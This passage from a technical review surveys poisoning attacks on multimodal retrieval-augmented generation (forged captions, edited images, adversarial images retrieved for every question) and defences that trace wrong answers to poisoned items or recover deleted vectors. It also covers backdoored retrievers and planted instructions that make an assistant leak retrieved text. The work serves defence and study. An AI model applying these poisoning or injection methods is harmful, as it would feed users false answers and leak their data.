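PoisonedRAG does not work unchanged on a store of image-text pairs. Liu and colleagues tested it on InfoSeek, a set of questions about photographs, pairing the poisoned texts with generated images. Only 5 per cent of the retrieved pairs were poisoned, and the attacker's answer never appeared. The retriever compares the user's photograph and question jointly with the image and text of each stored pair, so a suitable text alone isn't enough.

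Newer attacks differ in whether the attacker controls the image, the text or both. Liu and colleagues assume control of both, as do Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) in *MM-POISONRAG*. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, change only the text attached to an image, such as a caption or tag. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vis-Poison*, change only the image. Table cells with two results list them in the order of the two stores.

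| Attack | Attacker supplies | Store | Poisoned items | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, copied image | Image and text | InfoSeek, 481,782 pairs; OVEN, 335,135 pairs | 5 per question | 98%; 94% |
| Liu and colleagues, matching image | Image and text | The same | 5 per question | 90%; 86% |
| Ha and colleagues, local | Image and text | MMQA, 229 pairs; WebQA, 2,115 pairs | 1 per question | Up to 57%; up to 23% |
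| Ha and colleagues, global | Image and text | The same | 1 or 5 for all questions | No chosen answer; accuracy falls to 2–23%; 0–15% |
| Edemacu and Shokri | Text only | MMQA; WebQA | 1 per question | 37–92%; 24–67% |
| Liang and colleagues | Image only | COCO; Flickr30k, 30,000 entries each | 1 per question | 40–61%; 47–65% |

These rates can't be compared directly because the largest store is about two thousand times the size of the smallest, and the researchers counted success differently.

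### Control of both image and text

Each question in Liu and colleagues' experiments consists of a photograph and a text. For example, a user might submit a picture of the White House and ask which building it shows, and the attacker might want the answer to be Buckingham Palace. In the more successful version of the attack, which the researchers call dirty-label, each poisoned image-text pair contains the same photograph that the user will submit and a text supporting the false answer. The attacker needs no access to the retriever, because identical images already match as closely as possible. But the attacker must have the exact picture, which is plausible for a product photograph from a shop's website and much less so for a tourist's own snapshot.

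A moderator who compares the image with its text could spot the mismatch, so the second version, called clean-label, uses an image that fits the false text. A model generates this image from the text, and the attacker then alters its pixels slightly so that the retriever places the pair close to the user's question. This version requires access to the retriever and succeeds somewhat less often.

The attack's success also depends on the number of poisoned pairs. The attacker planted five and the retriever passed three pairs to the generator, so poisoned pairs could fill every place. When the researchers had the retriever pass on more than five pairs, the success of the matching-image version fell sharply, while the copied-image version stayed above 80 per cent. With ten poisoned pairs, the drop largely disappeared. In the five-pair attack, an operator who deletes the three pairs behind one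 wrong answer still has two in the store, which can be retrieved for the next user.

Liu and colleagues tested several defences with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the generator. The table gives the results on InfoSeek before and after each defence. The last three rows come from a smaller sample of 20 questions.

| Defence | Success with copied image | Success with matching image | Accuracy without an attack |
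|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the user's question | 98% → 95% | 94% → 74% | Not reported |
| Remove duplicate images | 98% → 54% | 94% → 94% | Not reported |
| Search with the image only | 100% → 85% | 95% → 60% | 95% → 35% |
| Search with the text only | 100% → 40% | 95% → 75% | 95% → 15% |
| Search with each separately and merge the results | 100% → 85% | 95% → 65% | 95% → 60% |

Removing duplicates leaves only one of the five copied images, which still produced the attacker's answer more than half the time. The matching images are all different, so removing duplicates has no effect on them. Changing the search weakens both attacks but damages the system's ordinary answers more than most operators would accept.

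The researchers also tried to clean the images in the OVEN store, a collection linked to Wikipedia entries, with a model that removes small pixel changes. The matching-image version of the attack depends on such changes, and its success rate fell by 66 percentage points. The copied-image version's rate fell by only 4 points. Cleaning took about 23 hours on four large graphics processors and reduced accuracy when there was no attack from 82 to 70 per cent.

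In their "local" attack, Ha and colleagues used one poisoned pair per question, consisting of a false but plausible caption and an image generated to match it. Without any access to the system, the attacker obtained the chosen answer for up to 46 per cent of the questions on MMQA, which draw on text, tables and images. With access to the retriever, this rose to 57 per cent.

In the same attack on WebQA, a set of questions about images from the web, the retriever selected the poisoned pair for 99.8 per cent of the questions, but the generator gave the attacker's chosen answer for only 23 per cent. Ha and colleagues suggest that the second retrieved pair gave the generator a chance to find the correct information. The system was also weak without an attack, answering only about 26 per cent of the questions correctly.

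A global attack aims to spoil the answers to all questions. The attacker constructs an image that means nothing to a person but that the retriever scores as similar to every question in the set. An attacker with access only to the retriever used five such items to reduce accuracy to 9 per cent on MMQA and 13 to 15 per cent on WebQA. An attacker with access to the retriever, the reranker and the generator reduced WebQA accuracy to between 0 and 0.6 per cent with a single item. Items made for one retriever worked poorly against another. A global attack should be easier to notice than a local one, because the system retrieves the same irrelevant image for questions on unrelated subjects. Deleting that image restores the answers to all those questions.

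The 2025 version of *MM-PoisonRAG* tests no defences, but the conference version (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that both forms of the attack get past existing ones. Liang and colleagues' comparison suggests an exception, a text checker that looks for attempts to bypass safety rules and then compares factual claims with the web. It frequently blocked the poisoned text from both MM-PoisonRAG and PoisonedRAG, because both attacks state the false claim in words.

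### Control of the text alone

News archives and online shops often control their images more strictly than the captions and tags attached to them. Edemacu and Shokri therefore assume that the attacker can't alter any image. In the systems they consider, an item's score for a question has one term for the image and one for the text:

score = α · sim(question, image) + (1 − α) · sim(question, text)

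The weight α lies between 0 and 1. If it is below 1, an attacker can raise the item's score by writing a caption to match the question, without changing the image. The generator then receives the false caption with a genuine photograph, which may make the claim look more credible.

The highest success rate, 92 per cent, was on MMQA with SigLIP as the retriever. Even without an attack, SigLIP found the right item for only 15 per cent of the questions, so a poisoned caption had little competition. With the three other retrievers, the attack's success rate on MMQA was between 37 and 53 per cent.

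Edemacu and Shokri also use a generous measure of success. They count an attack as successful when the system's answer appears word for word in the poisoned caption, whether or not the retriever selected that caption. On WebQA, SigLIP retrieved the poisoned caption for only 11 per cent of the questions, but the reported success rate was 24–25 per cent, so many of those answers must have matched the caption by chance. The fall in accuracy is better evidence of harm. With the other retrievers, accuracy on WebQA fell from 35–39 per cent to 5–8 per cent.

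They tried two defences. Rewording the question only lowered the attack's success rate on MMQA from 50.0 to 48.5 per cent, with CLIP as the retriever and BLIP-2 as the generator. The second defence compared each image with its caption, assuming that a poisoned caption would fit less well, but the similarity scores of clean and poisoned captions overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them reliably. This is unsurprising, because the attacker chooses captions that fit the image. For example, a caption can correctly describe a photograph of an airport and add one false sentence about the travel limit.

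### Control of the image alone

Liang and colleagues test the opposite case, in which the attacker cannot influence any text. Their system retrieves images for text questions and passes only the best match to the generator. It finds images either by searching model-written captions or by comparing the question with the images in a shared vector space. The attacker takes a genuine photograph related to the question and uses an image-editing model to change the detail that determines the answer.

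One of their examples pairs a photograph of a rooster with the question of how many toes a rooster has. A model asked for a caption describes the bird and its surroundings and doesn't need to count toes, so editing the foot can leave the caption unchanged. When the user asks about toes, however, the generator bases its answer on the edited foot. Liang and colleagues saw this difference inside Qwen3-VL-4B, an open multimodal model. Its attention was spread over the whole picture for the caption request but concentrated on the foot for the question about toes.

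The captioning model describes the image before anyone asks a question, so the caption may omit details that a later question depends on. The generator receives the question and the full image, including those details. A small edit to the image can therefore leave the caption almost unchanged but reverse the answer to a question about the edited spot.

A shared vector space offers little protection either, because one vector represents the whole picture. The researchers compared 180 edited images with their originals. Cosine distance, which is zero when two vectors point in the same direction, was below 0.2 for 98.9 per cent of the image vectors and 88.3 per cent of the caption vectors. An edited image is therefore about as easy to retrieve as the original.

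When the generator received the edited image, it gave the attacker's answer 70 per cent of the time on average. Colour changes worked best, at 87 per cent, followed by replaced objects at 83 per cent and altered signs at 79 per cent. Changes to the number or arrangement of objects worked only 54 to 58 per cent of the time, perhaps because generators are worse at judging such details.

The end-to-end rates of 40 to 65 per cent also count retrieval failures as failures, but they leave out edits that failed at the start. The researchers attempted 6,046 edits, and another model accepted 4,416 (73 per cent) as clear evidence for the wrong answer. An attacker who made only one attempt per question would therefore succeed less often than the published rates suggest, but nothing prevents a second attempt. The filler images were everyday photographs from two general collections. A store with several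 genuine pictures of the same bird or building would probably be harder to attack.

Defences that check for signs of an attack mostly failed on the 180 edited images in the defence tests. An image-forgery detector blocked 4 per cent of them. The text checker, which had often blocked attacks that used written claims, blocked only 23 per cent because it had access only to the automatic captions. When the edited image ranked first, passing three images to the generator instead of one lowered the attack success rate from 71 to 63 per cent.

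An operator who searches the captions for false statements may therefore miss a poisoned image. Rewriting the caption wouldn't help, because the generator reads the image itself. The operator has to find the image by checking it against the question that was answered wrongly, then delete the file.

### What the weights contribute

A forged travel page that someone uploads after training is not in the training set, so the forget set is empty and even a perfect unlearning procedure would have nothing to remove. The same is true of an edited photograph or a false caption, as long as the attacker changed only the retrieval store.

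Ha and colleagues describe one of their global attacks as retraining the retriever, reranker and generator, but the update rule they give changes only the image, so it is unclear whether the attack alters the models' weights. If it does, the weights would contain a backdoor, and deleting the image would not fully repair the system.

Correct knowledge in a generator's weights gives some protection against a poisoned image, though not much. Liang and colleagues first asked each generator the questions without any image. When it answered correctly, the edited image still led it to the attacker's answer in 62 per cent of cases on average. They had also sorted the questions into easy and hard by whether two other models could answer them without an image. The attack succeeded 63 per cent of the time on the easy questions and 76 per cent on the hard ones. A generator that has unlearned a topic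 may lose even this small protection and be easier to mislead with a poisoned item about it. This is a conjecture, because Liang and colleagues did not test unlearned models.

The forget set stays empty only as long as no model is trained on the contents of the retrieval store. If the company fine-tunes its generator on internal documents or the assistant's logged answers before anyone finds the forged page, the false limit becomes part of the training data. Deleting the page would then leave the copy in the training data.

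## Tracing a wrong answer back to the poisoned item

An operator must find a forged page before deleting it, and the store may hold millions of documents. Often the only clue is a user's report that an answer was wrong. Traceback means identifying the stored items that caused that answer. Finding poisoned training examples is a separate problem, because the retriever never fetches them.

A single report of a wrong answer narrows the search a great deal, because only items that ranked high enough to enter the context for that question can have affected the answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used this fact to build RAGForensics, which they describe as the first traceback system for RAG.

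### Retrieve, judge, remove and repeat

RAGForensics needs the question, the reported wrong answer and full access to the store. The operator must be able to query the retriever, but doesn't need its weights or the generator's. The search has four steps:

1. The retriever fetches the k best items for the reported question.
2. A language model acting as judge receives the question, the wrong answer and one item at a time. It decides whether the item pushes towards that answer.
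3. The system removes every item that the judge blames.
4. The retriever fetches the k best items from what is left, and the cycle repeats until the judge has cleared all k.

The prompt tells the judge to disregard whether the item is true, so the judge doesn't need to know the real travel limit.

Suppose k is 5, an employee has reported the answer 900, and an attacker has uploaded three forged pages.

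| Rank at the start | Stored item | Enters the top five | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forged "Travel policy, current version": 900 | Round 1 | Removed |
| 2 | Genuine travel policy: 400 | Round 1 | Cleared |
| 3 | Staff newsletter: 400 | Round 1 | Cleared |
| 4 | Common questions about expenses: 400 | Round 1 | Cleared |
| 5 | How to book trains: no limit given | Round 1 | Cleared |
| 6 | Forged memo: 900 | Round 2 | Removed |
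| 7 | Forged meeting minutes: 900 | Round 3 | Removed |
| 8 | How to submit receipts: no limit given | Round 4 | Cleared |

Removing the forged policy page frees one place, and the forged memo moves into it. Removing the memo brings up the minutes. The search ends in round 4, when all five retrieved items are clean. A fourth forged page at rank 12 would stay in the store, because the search stops before reaching that rank.

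Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics on 50 wrong answers for each combination of three attacks and three question sets. The attacks were two versions of PoisonedRAG and one that plants an instruction instead of a false claim. Each question had five poisoned texts, and GPT-4o-mini served as both generator and judge. RAGForensics found 97 to 100 per cent of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged 0.4 to 2.7 per cent of the clean ones. At the highest of those rates, the operator would lose one good document in every seven or eight searches if about five clean texts were judged per search.

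Simpler methods did worse. When the researchers asked the generator to explain which texts it had used, its explanations left out 17 to 33 per cent of the PoisonedRAG texts, though they included almost all the planted instructions. Using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, they found none of the poisoned texts on Natural Questions.

After the researchers removed the traced texts, the attacker's answer disappeared on Natural Questions and MS MARCO. It survived in 6 to 12 per cent of cases on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. But the system then answered only 40 to 84 per cent of the questions correctly, because removing the false texts didn't supply the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a short correct text for each question, enclosed in a marker, and told the generator to trust marked text over all other text.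 This raised accuracy to at least 96 per cent, but they measured it on questions whose answers they had just added to the store. The marker has to stay secret, because an attacker who learned it could put it around a false claim.

### Finding the sentence inside the page

RAGOrigin, a related system from *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score. It narrows the store to a few dozen candidates, scores each for its responsibility for the wrong answer, and sets the cut-off between poisoned and clean separately for each case. Like RAGForensics, it identifies whole texts, so if the attacker has added one sentence about a 900-euro limit to a long, otherwise genuine policy page, deleting that page would also delete the rules on booking and insurance.

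In *Needle-in-RAG*, Cui and Liu (2026) propose RAGCharacter, which locates the words responsible for a wrong answer. The system must log every answer, along with the exact prompt and the position of each retrieved passage in that prompt. After a wrong answer is reported, RAGCharacter reruns the generator on the logged prompt with parts of the text masked. If masking a part makes the wrong answer go away, that part is a suspect.

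RAGCharacter first finds the highest-ranked passage that contains the wrong answer and masks only those words, here "900". If the generator then stops answering 900, the search ends after one extra run. Otherwise, it masks up to five whole passages, one at a time, and keeps the one whose absence weakens the wrong answer most. Within that passage, it tests up to five sentences, then up to twelve shorter phrases, and finally cuts down the best phrase in up to six steps. If the wrong answer persists, the process can repeat twice, so a hard case can take three rounds of 30 or more generator runs each.

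RAGCharacter reports the wording that states the wrong answer and the shortest text it found whose removal stops that answer. These may differ. On the altered policy page, for example, "900 euros" might state the answer, but the generator might give that answer only because of the nearby words "replaces all earlier limits".

Cui and Liu tested the method with six generators on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, using the attacks AdvDecoding, CorpusPoison, GASLITE and both versions of PoisonedRAG. Their main measure, a character-level F1 score, combines the share of marked characters that belong to the planted text with the share of the planted text that was marked. Averaged over the generators, the score was 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO, depending on the attack, where 1 is perfect. GASLITE's planted text was the hardest to locate on both datasets.

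These scores cover only cases where the generator's answer matched a planted claim. On MS MARCO, between 25 and 48 per cent of the responses from five of the six generators were answers that matched no planted claim, and some of those may have been correct. This selection favours a method that starts by searching for the words of the wrong answer. Cui and Liu acknowledge that RAGCharacter may work better on attacks that state the false answer outright. If a forged page gave the limit as "three times 300 euros", the shortcut would find no match, and only the slower masking tests would remain.

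RAGCharacter also never searches the store. In the example with three forged pages, it could find only the forged policy page, because the memo and the minutes had not reached the generator. Cui and Liu did not test whether masking a sentence in the store still works after the operator re-indexes the passage and reruns the search.

### An alarm without a complaint

Both methods need somebody to notice a mistake. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, which checks the retrieved documents before the generator answers. PoisonedRAG-style attackers tend to plant several documents with the same false answer, so TRACE raises an alarm if the same few words strongly influence the generator across many documents.

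TRACE measures the influence of each token (a word or piece of a word) in a document by

influence(x_i) = ‖ ∇_{x_i} log P(y | x) ‖

x is the document, x_i is the vector for its i-th token, and y is the fixed phrase "Yes, the answer is:". The gradient ∇ measures how much a small change in x_i would change the probability that the generator outputs y. Computing it requires access to the generator's weights, so a company can't do this for a model it can use only through an interface.

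TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each document, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps those that occur in enough documents. It then repeats the calculation with each remaining phrase in place of y. If a word from the phrase is again among the three most influential tokens in enough documents, TRACE flags the retrieved set as poisoned.

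Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on PoisonedRAG with five retrieved documents. A balanced setting required a phrase to occur in four documents and pass the second check in three. It flagged 88 per cent of the attacked questions and 13 per cent of the clean ones. A more sensitive setting detected over 90 per cent of attacks with nearly all generators, and a stricter one reduced false alarms to about 8 per cent, but no single setting did both.

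The balanced figures come from retrieved sets in which all five documents were poisoned. The detection rate fell to 23 per cent with three poisoned documents out of five, and to 10 per cent with one. Lowering both thresholds to two documents raised the rate for a single poisoned document to 68 per cent. But TRACE named a word from the attacker's answer in only 8 per cent of those tests, so most of the alarms did not identify that answer.

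TRACE can also raise a false alarm when genuine documents agree. In the travel example, the first five results contain one forged page that says 900 and three genuine pages that say 400. With a threshold of three documents, TRACE would be more likely to flag 400 than 900. Chen and colleagues tested 17 clean sets in which at least three passages supported the correct answer, and the false-alarm rate rose from 13 to 39 per cent. Retrieving more documents without changing the thresholds also raised the rate, to 58 per cent with ten documents and 85 per cent with twenty.

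Even a 13 per cent false-alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. If 10 questions in 10,000 are under attack, the balanced setting would produce about 9 correct alarms and 1,300 false ones. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE for first-stage screening, not for blocking answers automatically. TRACE could also supply the suspect answer that RAGForensics otherwise needs from a user, since the balanced setting identified at least one word of the attacker's answer in 81 per cent of attacks.

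### Comparing the three

| | RAGForensics | RAGCharacter | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | A reported wrong answer | A reported wrong answer and a log of the prompt | The retrieved documents |
| Access needed | Store, retriever and a judge model | Log and generator, without its weights | The generator's weights |
| Result | Whole texts to remove | A passage and the words responsible | An alarm and suspect words |
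| Attacks tested | PoisonedRAG (two versions), planted instructions | PoisonedRAG (two versions), AdvDecoding, CorpusPoison, GASLITE | PoisonedRAG |
| Detection | 97–100% of poisoned texts | Character F1 of 0.69–0.98 | 88% of attacked questions |
| False positives | 0.4–2.7% of clean texts | 0–23% of marked characters | 13% of clean questions |
| Cost per question | One judge call per text in each round | One extra generator run, or 30 and more per round | About 4 seconds for five documents |

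The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A false positive for RAGForensics is a good document that the operator may lose, while for RAGCharacter it is a few extra characters around the right sentence.

RAGForensics has been compared directly with a competing method twice, both times by the competing method's designers. Cui and Liu, who designed RAGCharacter, first scored RAGForensics unchanged, character by character, a test it was bound to fail because it marks whole passages. They then built a version that picks out a short quotation. With four open-weight generators on Natural Questions, this version scored 0.36 to 0.72, compared with 0.85 to 0.98 for RAGCharacter. Cui and Liu describe their adaptations as best-effort versions.

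Chen and colleagues report that RAGForensics detected 85 to 99 per cent of attacks and TRACE detected 95 to 100 per cent. TRACE took about one second per question with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini, compared with five to nine seconds for RAGForensics. However, Chen and colleagues used small generators of 4 to 8 billion parameters as the judges, whereas Zhang and colleagues had used GPT-4o-mini. Chen's team also ran TRACE at a sensitive setting and left false alarms out of the comparison.

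### Missing complaints and misleading traces

If the retriever selects a poisoned document only when a question contains a trigger, such as the word "Lisbon", nobody will complain until someone asks about Lisbon. Even then, users may not notice anything wrong, since the planted command could make the assistant email its retrieved passages to the attacker while still answering correctly. If a user does complain, the operator needs the exact question, because a reworded version without the trigger would retrieve other documents. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Cui and Liu tested their methods on such documents. TRACE doesn't need a complaint, but Chen and colleagues exclude single-document attacks from its validated scope.

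Untargeted attacks are another gap. RAGForensics looks for texts that support the reported answer, and a text that makes the generator answer at random doesn't support any particular answer.

RAGForensics can also remove a correct document, because the judge doesn't check whether documents are true. Suppose the company really does raise the limit to 900 euros and uploads a new page, while several old pages still say 400. An employee who remembers the old limit reports 900 as a mistake, and the judge flags the only page that is up to date. Tran and colleagues describe a group of filters that treat a document as suspicious when it disagrees with the rest of the retrieved evidence. These filters would make the same error even without a report.

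A malicious user could exploit the same weakness by reporting a correct answer as wrong. If the user reports 400 as an error, the judge would flag every genuine page that gives this limit. Cui and Liu assume in their threat model that users report honestly. A person should therefore check the flagged items before any are permanently deleted.

A trace can also mislead when the fault is in the weights. In case (c) of the travel example, a backdoor makes the retriever return the genuine rule for intercontinental trips. The judge would flag this rule, and removing it might well stop the wrong answer, but the company would lose a correct rule and keep the backdoor. In case (b), the backdoor is in the generator and every retrieved text is correct, so the judge flags none of them and the assistant still answers 900. Zhang and colleagues treat a wrong answer that survives the clean-up as proof that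 no attack caused it, an inference that holds for poisoned texts but fails when the weights are poisoned.

The judge is a language model reading text that an attacker may have written. Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of misleading it. In one test they added a sentence to each poisoned text claiming that it would lead to the correct answer, and in another they inserted the correct answer into the text. RAGForensics still missed fewer than 5 per cent of the poisoned texts. But the researchers didn't try ordering the judge to return a particular verdict, or optimise the wording against it the way attackers optimise passages against a retriever, so a more determined attacker might do better.

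### What a trace through images would have to compare

The tests of RAGForensics, RAGCharacter and TRACE all used text. The other traceback tools in Tran and colleagues' survey link an answer to segments of the context, to documents or to datasets, and the survey's discussion of multimodal RAG covers only attacks. It is therefore still an open question how well traceback works on a store with images.

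The cycle of retrieving, judging and removing could stay the same, but the judge would have to be a multimodal model and would have more to examine in each item.

| Part of the item | What it might reveal | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Image | An edited detail, such as the rooster's toes | Delete the file |
| Caption | A false sentence under a genuine photograph | Correct the caption |
| Text extracted from the image | The wording of a photographed forged notice | Delete the file and the extracted text |
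| Metadata | A false title or tag, or an uploader linked to other suspects | Correct the entry and check the uploader's other items |

A judge that disregards truth would have an advantage here, because it wouldn't have to recognise that a photograph had been edited. Forgery detectors missed nearly all of Liang and colleagues' edited photographs. The judge would only have to see that the picture supports the reported number of toes. It would need the question, the wrong answer and the image itself, not only the caption, and it would have to count the toes the same way the generator did.

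The judge would have to assess the whole item before checking each part separately. A photograph of a sign that reads "900" and the caption "New limit per trip" are each harmless alone, but together they state the false limit. Running the generator again with the image masked, and then with the caption masked, could show which of them the wrong answer depends on.

TRACE would be harder to adapt to images because it counts words that recur across documents, and two pictures with the same false detail may share no image vector. The judge would probably also miss the meaningless image from Ha and colleagues' global attack, because that image supports no particular answer. A better clue would be that the image is retrieved for unrelated questions.

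## What remains after a stored item is deleted

Suppose the company traces the wrong travel limit to the forged page and deletes that page from its database. Searches stop returning the page at once, but its vector may stay on disk for months, and a summary that another model wrote last week may still give the limit as 900 euros. A thief who copies the disk could exploit the vector, and the summary can mislead the next employee who asks about the limit.

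### Why databases keep deleted vectors

To find the closest vectors quickly, a search most often uses an index called a Hierarchical Navigable Small World (HNSW) graph, designed by Malkov and Yashunin. Each vector is a node with links to a limited number of near neighbours, for example 16. The bottom layer holds all the nodes, and each layer above it holds a smaller selection. A search starts at the top, keeps moving to the neighbour closest to the question, and drops down a layer when no neighbour is closer than the current node. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the store's size, so searching a million vectors takes only about twice as many steps as searching a thousand.

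The links make deletion difficult. If the forged page's node connects two groups of nodes, removing it can prevent searches from reaching one of them. *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (2024) describes how insertions and deletions leave some points in the store that no search can reach. One repair is to link all the deleted node's neighbours to each other. According to *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025), a search then works as it did before, but a node with 16 neighbours could need 120 new links. Rebuilding the whole index also works, but takes more computation as the store grows.

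Databases therefore tend to use soft deletion, which marks the record as deleted but leaves its vector and links in place. Searches still pass through the record's node, but the software drops the record from the results.

Culatana and Li (2026), in *Beyond Output Filtering*, tested whether Faiss, a widely used search library, still uses deleted vectors during searches. They marked 70 per cent of 114,516 vectors as deleted and ran the same searches with and without the library's own filter. Faiss made 1,535,152 distance calculations in both cases, so the filter saved no work. When they replayed 100 of the searches, every one compared the query with at least one deleted vector. No deleted item appeared in the results, and a rebuilt index no longer used the deleted vectors.

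Soft deletion can also make the remaining items harder to find. Culatana and Li built a search that skips deleted vectors and repairs the links around them. When the deletions were concentrated in one region of the vector space, this search found more of the true ten nearest remaining vectors than Faiss's filter did, by 4 percentage points when half the vectors were deleted and by 42 points when nine tenths were. A rebuilt index did best, finding at least 97 per cent at every deletion rate. The methods hardly differed when the deletions were scattered at random. After an operator removes many forged pages on one topic, searches may therefore miss the genuine pages on that topic, and rebuilding the index helps avoid this.

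### What a thief can read from a deleted vector

*Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of a deleted text an attacker can recover from its vector. The assumed attacker can read the database's files, perhaps as a dishonest administrator or through a stolen backup, but cannot access the original text.

The researchers loaded 5,000 Wikipedia excerpts into each of three systems and deleted 10 per cent. They extracted all 500 deleted vectors, practically unchanged, from ChromaDB's index file. The Faiss index they used has no delete function, so every vector was still there. The paper also counts Weaviate as confirmed to retain deleted vectors, but the researchers couldn't read its file format. They saw only that its files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion, which suggests but doesn't prove that the vectors remained.

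The researchers used a model called Vec2Text to turn a stolen vector back into text. Vec2Text proposes a text, computes its vector, and revises the text to bring that vector closer to the stolen one. For photographs, the researchers compared the deleted image's CLIP vector with those of labelled images still in the store.

| Deleted records | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|
| 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people | 25.5% of names, 46.4% of locations, 6.2% of organisations |
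| 1,000 invented patient records | 49.9% of surnames, 28.0% of diagnoses, no dates of birth |
| 100 real intensive-care notes (MIMIC-III) | Almost nothing |
| 158 photographs of faces | The right person in 99% of cases |

The recovered texts are fragments. The biographies scored 0.185 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share and is 1 for identical texts. Text recovered from Wikipedia excerpts scored about 0.073 even when added noise had erased the original from the vectors, because any two English texts overlap a little. But a fragment can still identify a patient if it contains their surname. Guessing does not explain the surnames, because Vec2Text often produced names from random vectors but never a correct one.

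On the intensive-care notes, the ROUGE-L score was about 0.005. Chakraborttii and colleagues attribute the low score to the inversion model, which was trained on ordinary prose, and note that the vectors were intact. Retraining the model on medical text raised the score to 0.077, and a wider search for candidate texts raised it to 0.232, but the retraining data included notes from MIMIC-III itself. A company that keeps such vectors is protected only if nobody builds a better inversion model.

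The paper also claims that an attacker doesn't need to know which model made the vectors, but the support for this is weaker. The researchers used three other embedding models to compare 50 finished reconstructions with the originals. This shows that the texts were similar in meaning, but the researchers didn't test an attack on vectors from those models. When they tried to reconstruct text from an OpenAI model's vectors, the ROUGE-L score was 0.020.

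The result for faces also depends on what else is in the store, because the attack identifies a person by finding other labelled photographs of them, not by reconstructing the face. If all of a person's photographs have been deleted from the store, the attacker needs a labelled one from elsewhere.

### Destroying the key instead of the vector

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting a user's vectors and destroying the key when the user asks for deletion. Without the key, the bytes on disk look like random noise, and in the experiments the attack recovered nothing. The procedure took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors, compared with 2.25 seconds for rebuilding the index. One key covers all of a user's vectors from a given period, so the method suits erasing a whole account better than deleting a single page.

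All of this depends on no copy of the key surviving. The researchers warn that SQLite, the small database in which ChromaDB records its deletions, only marks a deleted row's space as free, so a key stored there could still be read from the disk. They recommend keeping keys in separate hardware or overwriting them. The text of a document deleted from such a database could also still be read, and an attacker would then not need to invert the vector.

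The method also produces a signed record of each deletion for auditors. The signature covers the user's identifier, the old and new key periods, and the time. The record can show that the operator logged a key change, but not that every copy of the old key is gone.

In the paper's comparison of remedies, a full rebuild scores as badly as soft deletion, because an attacker may have copied the index before the rebuild. Key destruction also fails by that standard, since the researchers concede that vectors copied before the key change stay readable. Encryption protects an old backup only if the vectors in it were already encrypted and the key was stored elsewhere. The encrypted vectors also stay in the graph as random points, and in the test the share of correct items among the top ten results fell from 100 to 90.4 per cent. The operator therefore still has to clean up the index at some point.

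Chakraborttii and colleagues present soft deletion as a possible breach of Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which gives people a right to have personal data erased "without undue delay". They argue that an empty search result doesn't prove erasure. They also make the stricter claim that erasure must be verifiable and irreversible and must extend to backups, citing Guidelines 05/2019 of the European Data Protection Board. Those guidelines appear to concern the removal of results from search engines, so they may be a poor basis for a rule about database files. The technical finding doesn't depend on the legal argument, but a company should take legal advice before treating the paper's interpretation of the law as settled.

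### Whether a deleted record still influences searches

A deleted record may still affect searches, because HNSW changes the links around a record when inserting it. This residue would matter even to people who can't read the files. In *Ghost Echoes*, which shares an author with *Ghost Vectors*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) claim to have measured this influence from search results alone.

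One good definition of complete erasure requires search results after deletion to be statistically indistinguishable from those of a store that never held the record. This is the standard for exact unlearning, applied to the store instead of the model's weights.

The measurement, however, compares the results before deletion with the results after it. For each question the researchers took the average of the retrieved vectors, called the centroid, and calculated how far it moved:

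drift = ‖ centroid before − centroid after ‖

One experiment used 500 invented patient records in ChromaDB, with five retrieved at a time. Over 54 trials, deleting the target record gave a median drift of 0.1522, compared with 0.0412 for deleting another record from the same cluster as a control. The target's drift was larger in 53 of the 54 trials.

The paper's example shows the problem using two-dimensional vectors and three results per search. The last row of the table adds the comparison the definition requires. It uses exact search, which compares the question with every vector.

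| Store | Three best results | Centroid |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | (0.9, 0.2), (0.7, 0.4), (0.8, 0.1) | (0.800, 0.233) |
| After deletion | (0.7, 0.4), (0.8, 0.1), (0.5, 0.6) | (0.667, 0.367) |
| Record never inserted | (0.7, 0.4), (0.8, 0.1), (0.5, 0.6) | (0.667, 0.367) |

The drift between the first two rows is about 0.19, which Mukkuzhi and colleagues attribute to links that the deleted record left behind. But the store that never held the record returns the same three results as the store after deletion, so the residual influence is zero by the paper's definition.

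In general, if deletion removes the record x from the k results and the next-best record n takes its place, then

drift = ‖ x − n ‖ / k

In the example, this is 0.566 / 3, or 0.19. With five results, a drift of 0.1522 means that the deleted record and its replacement were about 0.76 apart. For vectors of length 1, that distance corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.71, which is ordinary for two records on related subjects. A perfect deletion would also produce a drift of 0.1522.

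The control doesn't correct for this, because the researchers chose control records from outside the original top five. Deleting such a record leaves the results of an exact search unchanged, whereas deleting the target, which was always in first place, changes them every time. Another record from the top five would have been a fairer control. It is also unclear why the control's drift was 0.0412 and not zero. HNSW search is approximate, but it should miss very little with only 500 records.

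Mukkuzhi and colleagues then rebuilt the index from scratch without the deleted record, and the drift was still 0.1522. A rebuild never processes the deleted record, so nothing in the new graph can depend on it. The paper argues that a rebuild gives a correct graph for the surviving documents but can't restore the layout that would have existed if the record had never been inserted. However, it does produce that layout if the remaining records are inserted with the same order and random choices as they would have been without the deleted one. If the order differs, the layout may differ too, but that difference carries no information about the deleted record. Drift that remains after a full rebuild is therefore evidence that the measure detects the record's absence, not its influence.

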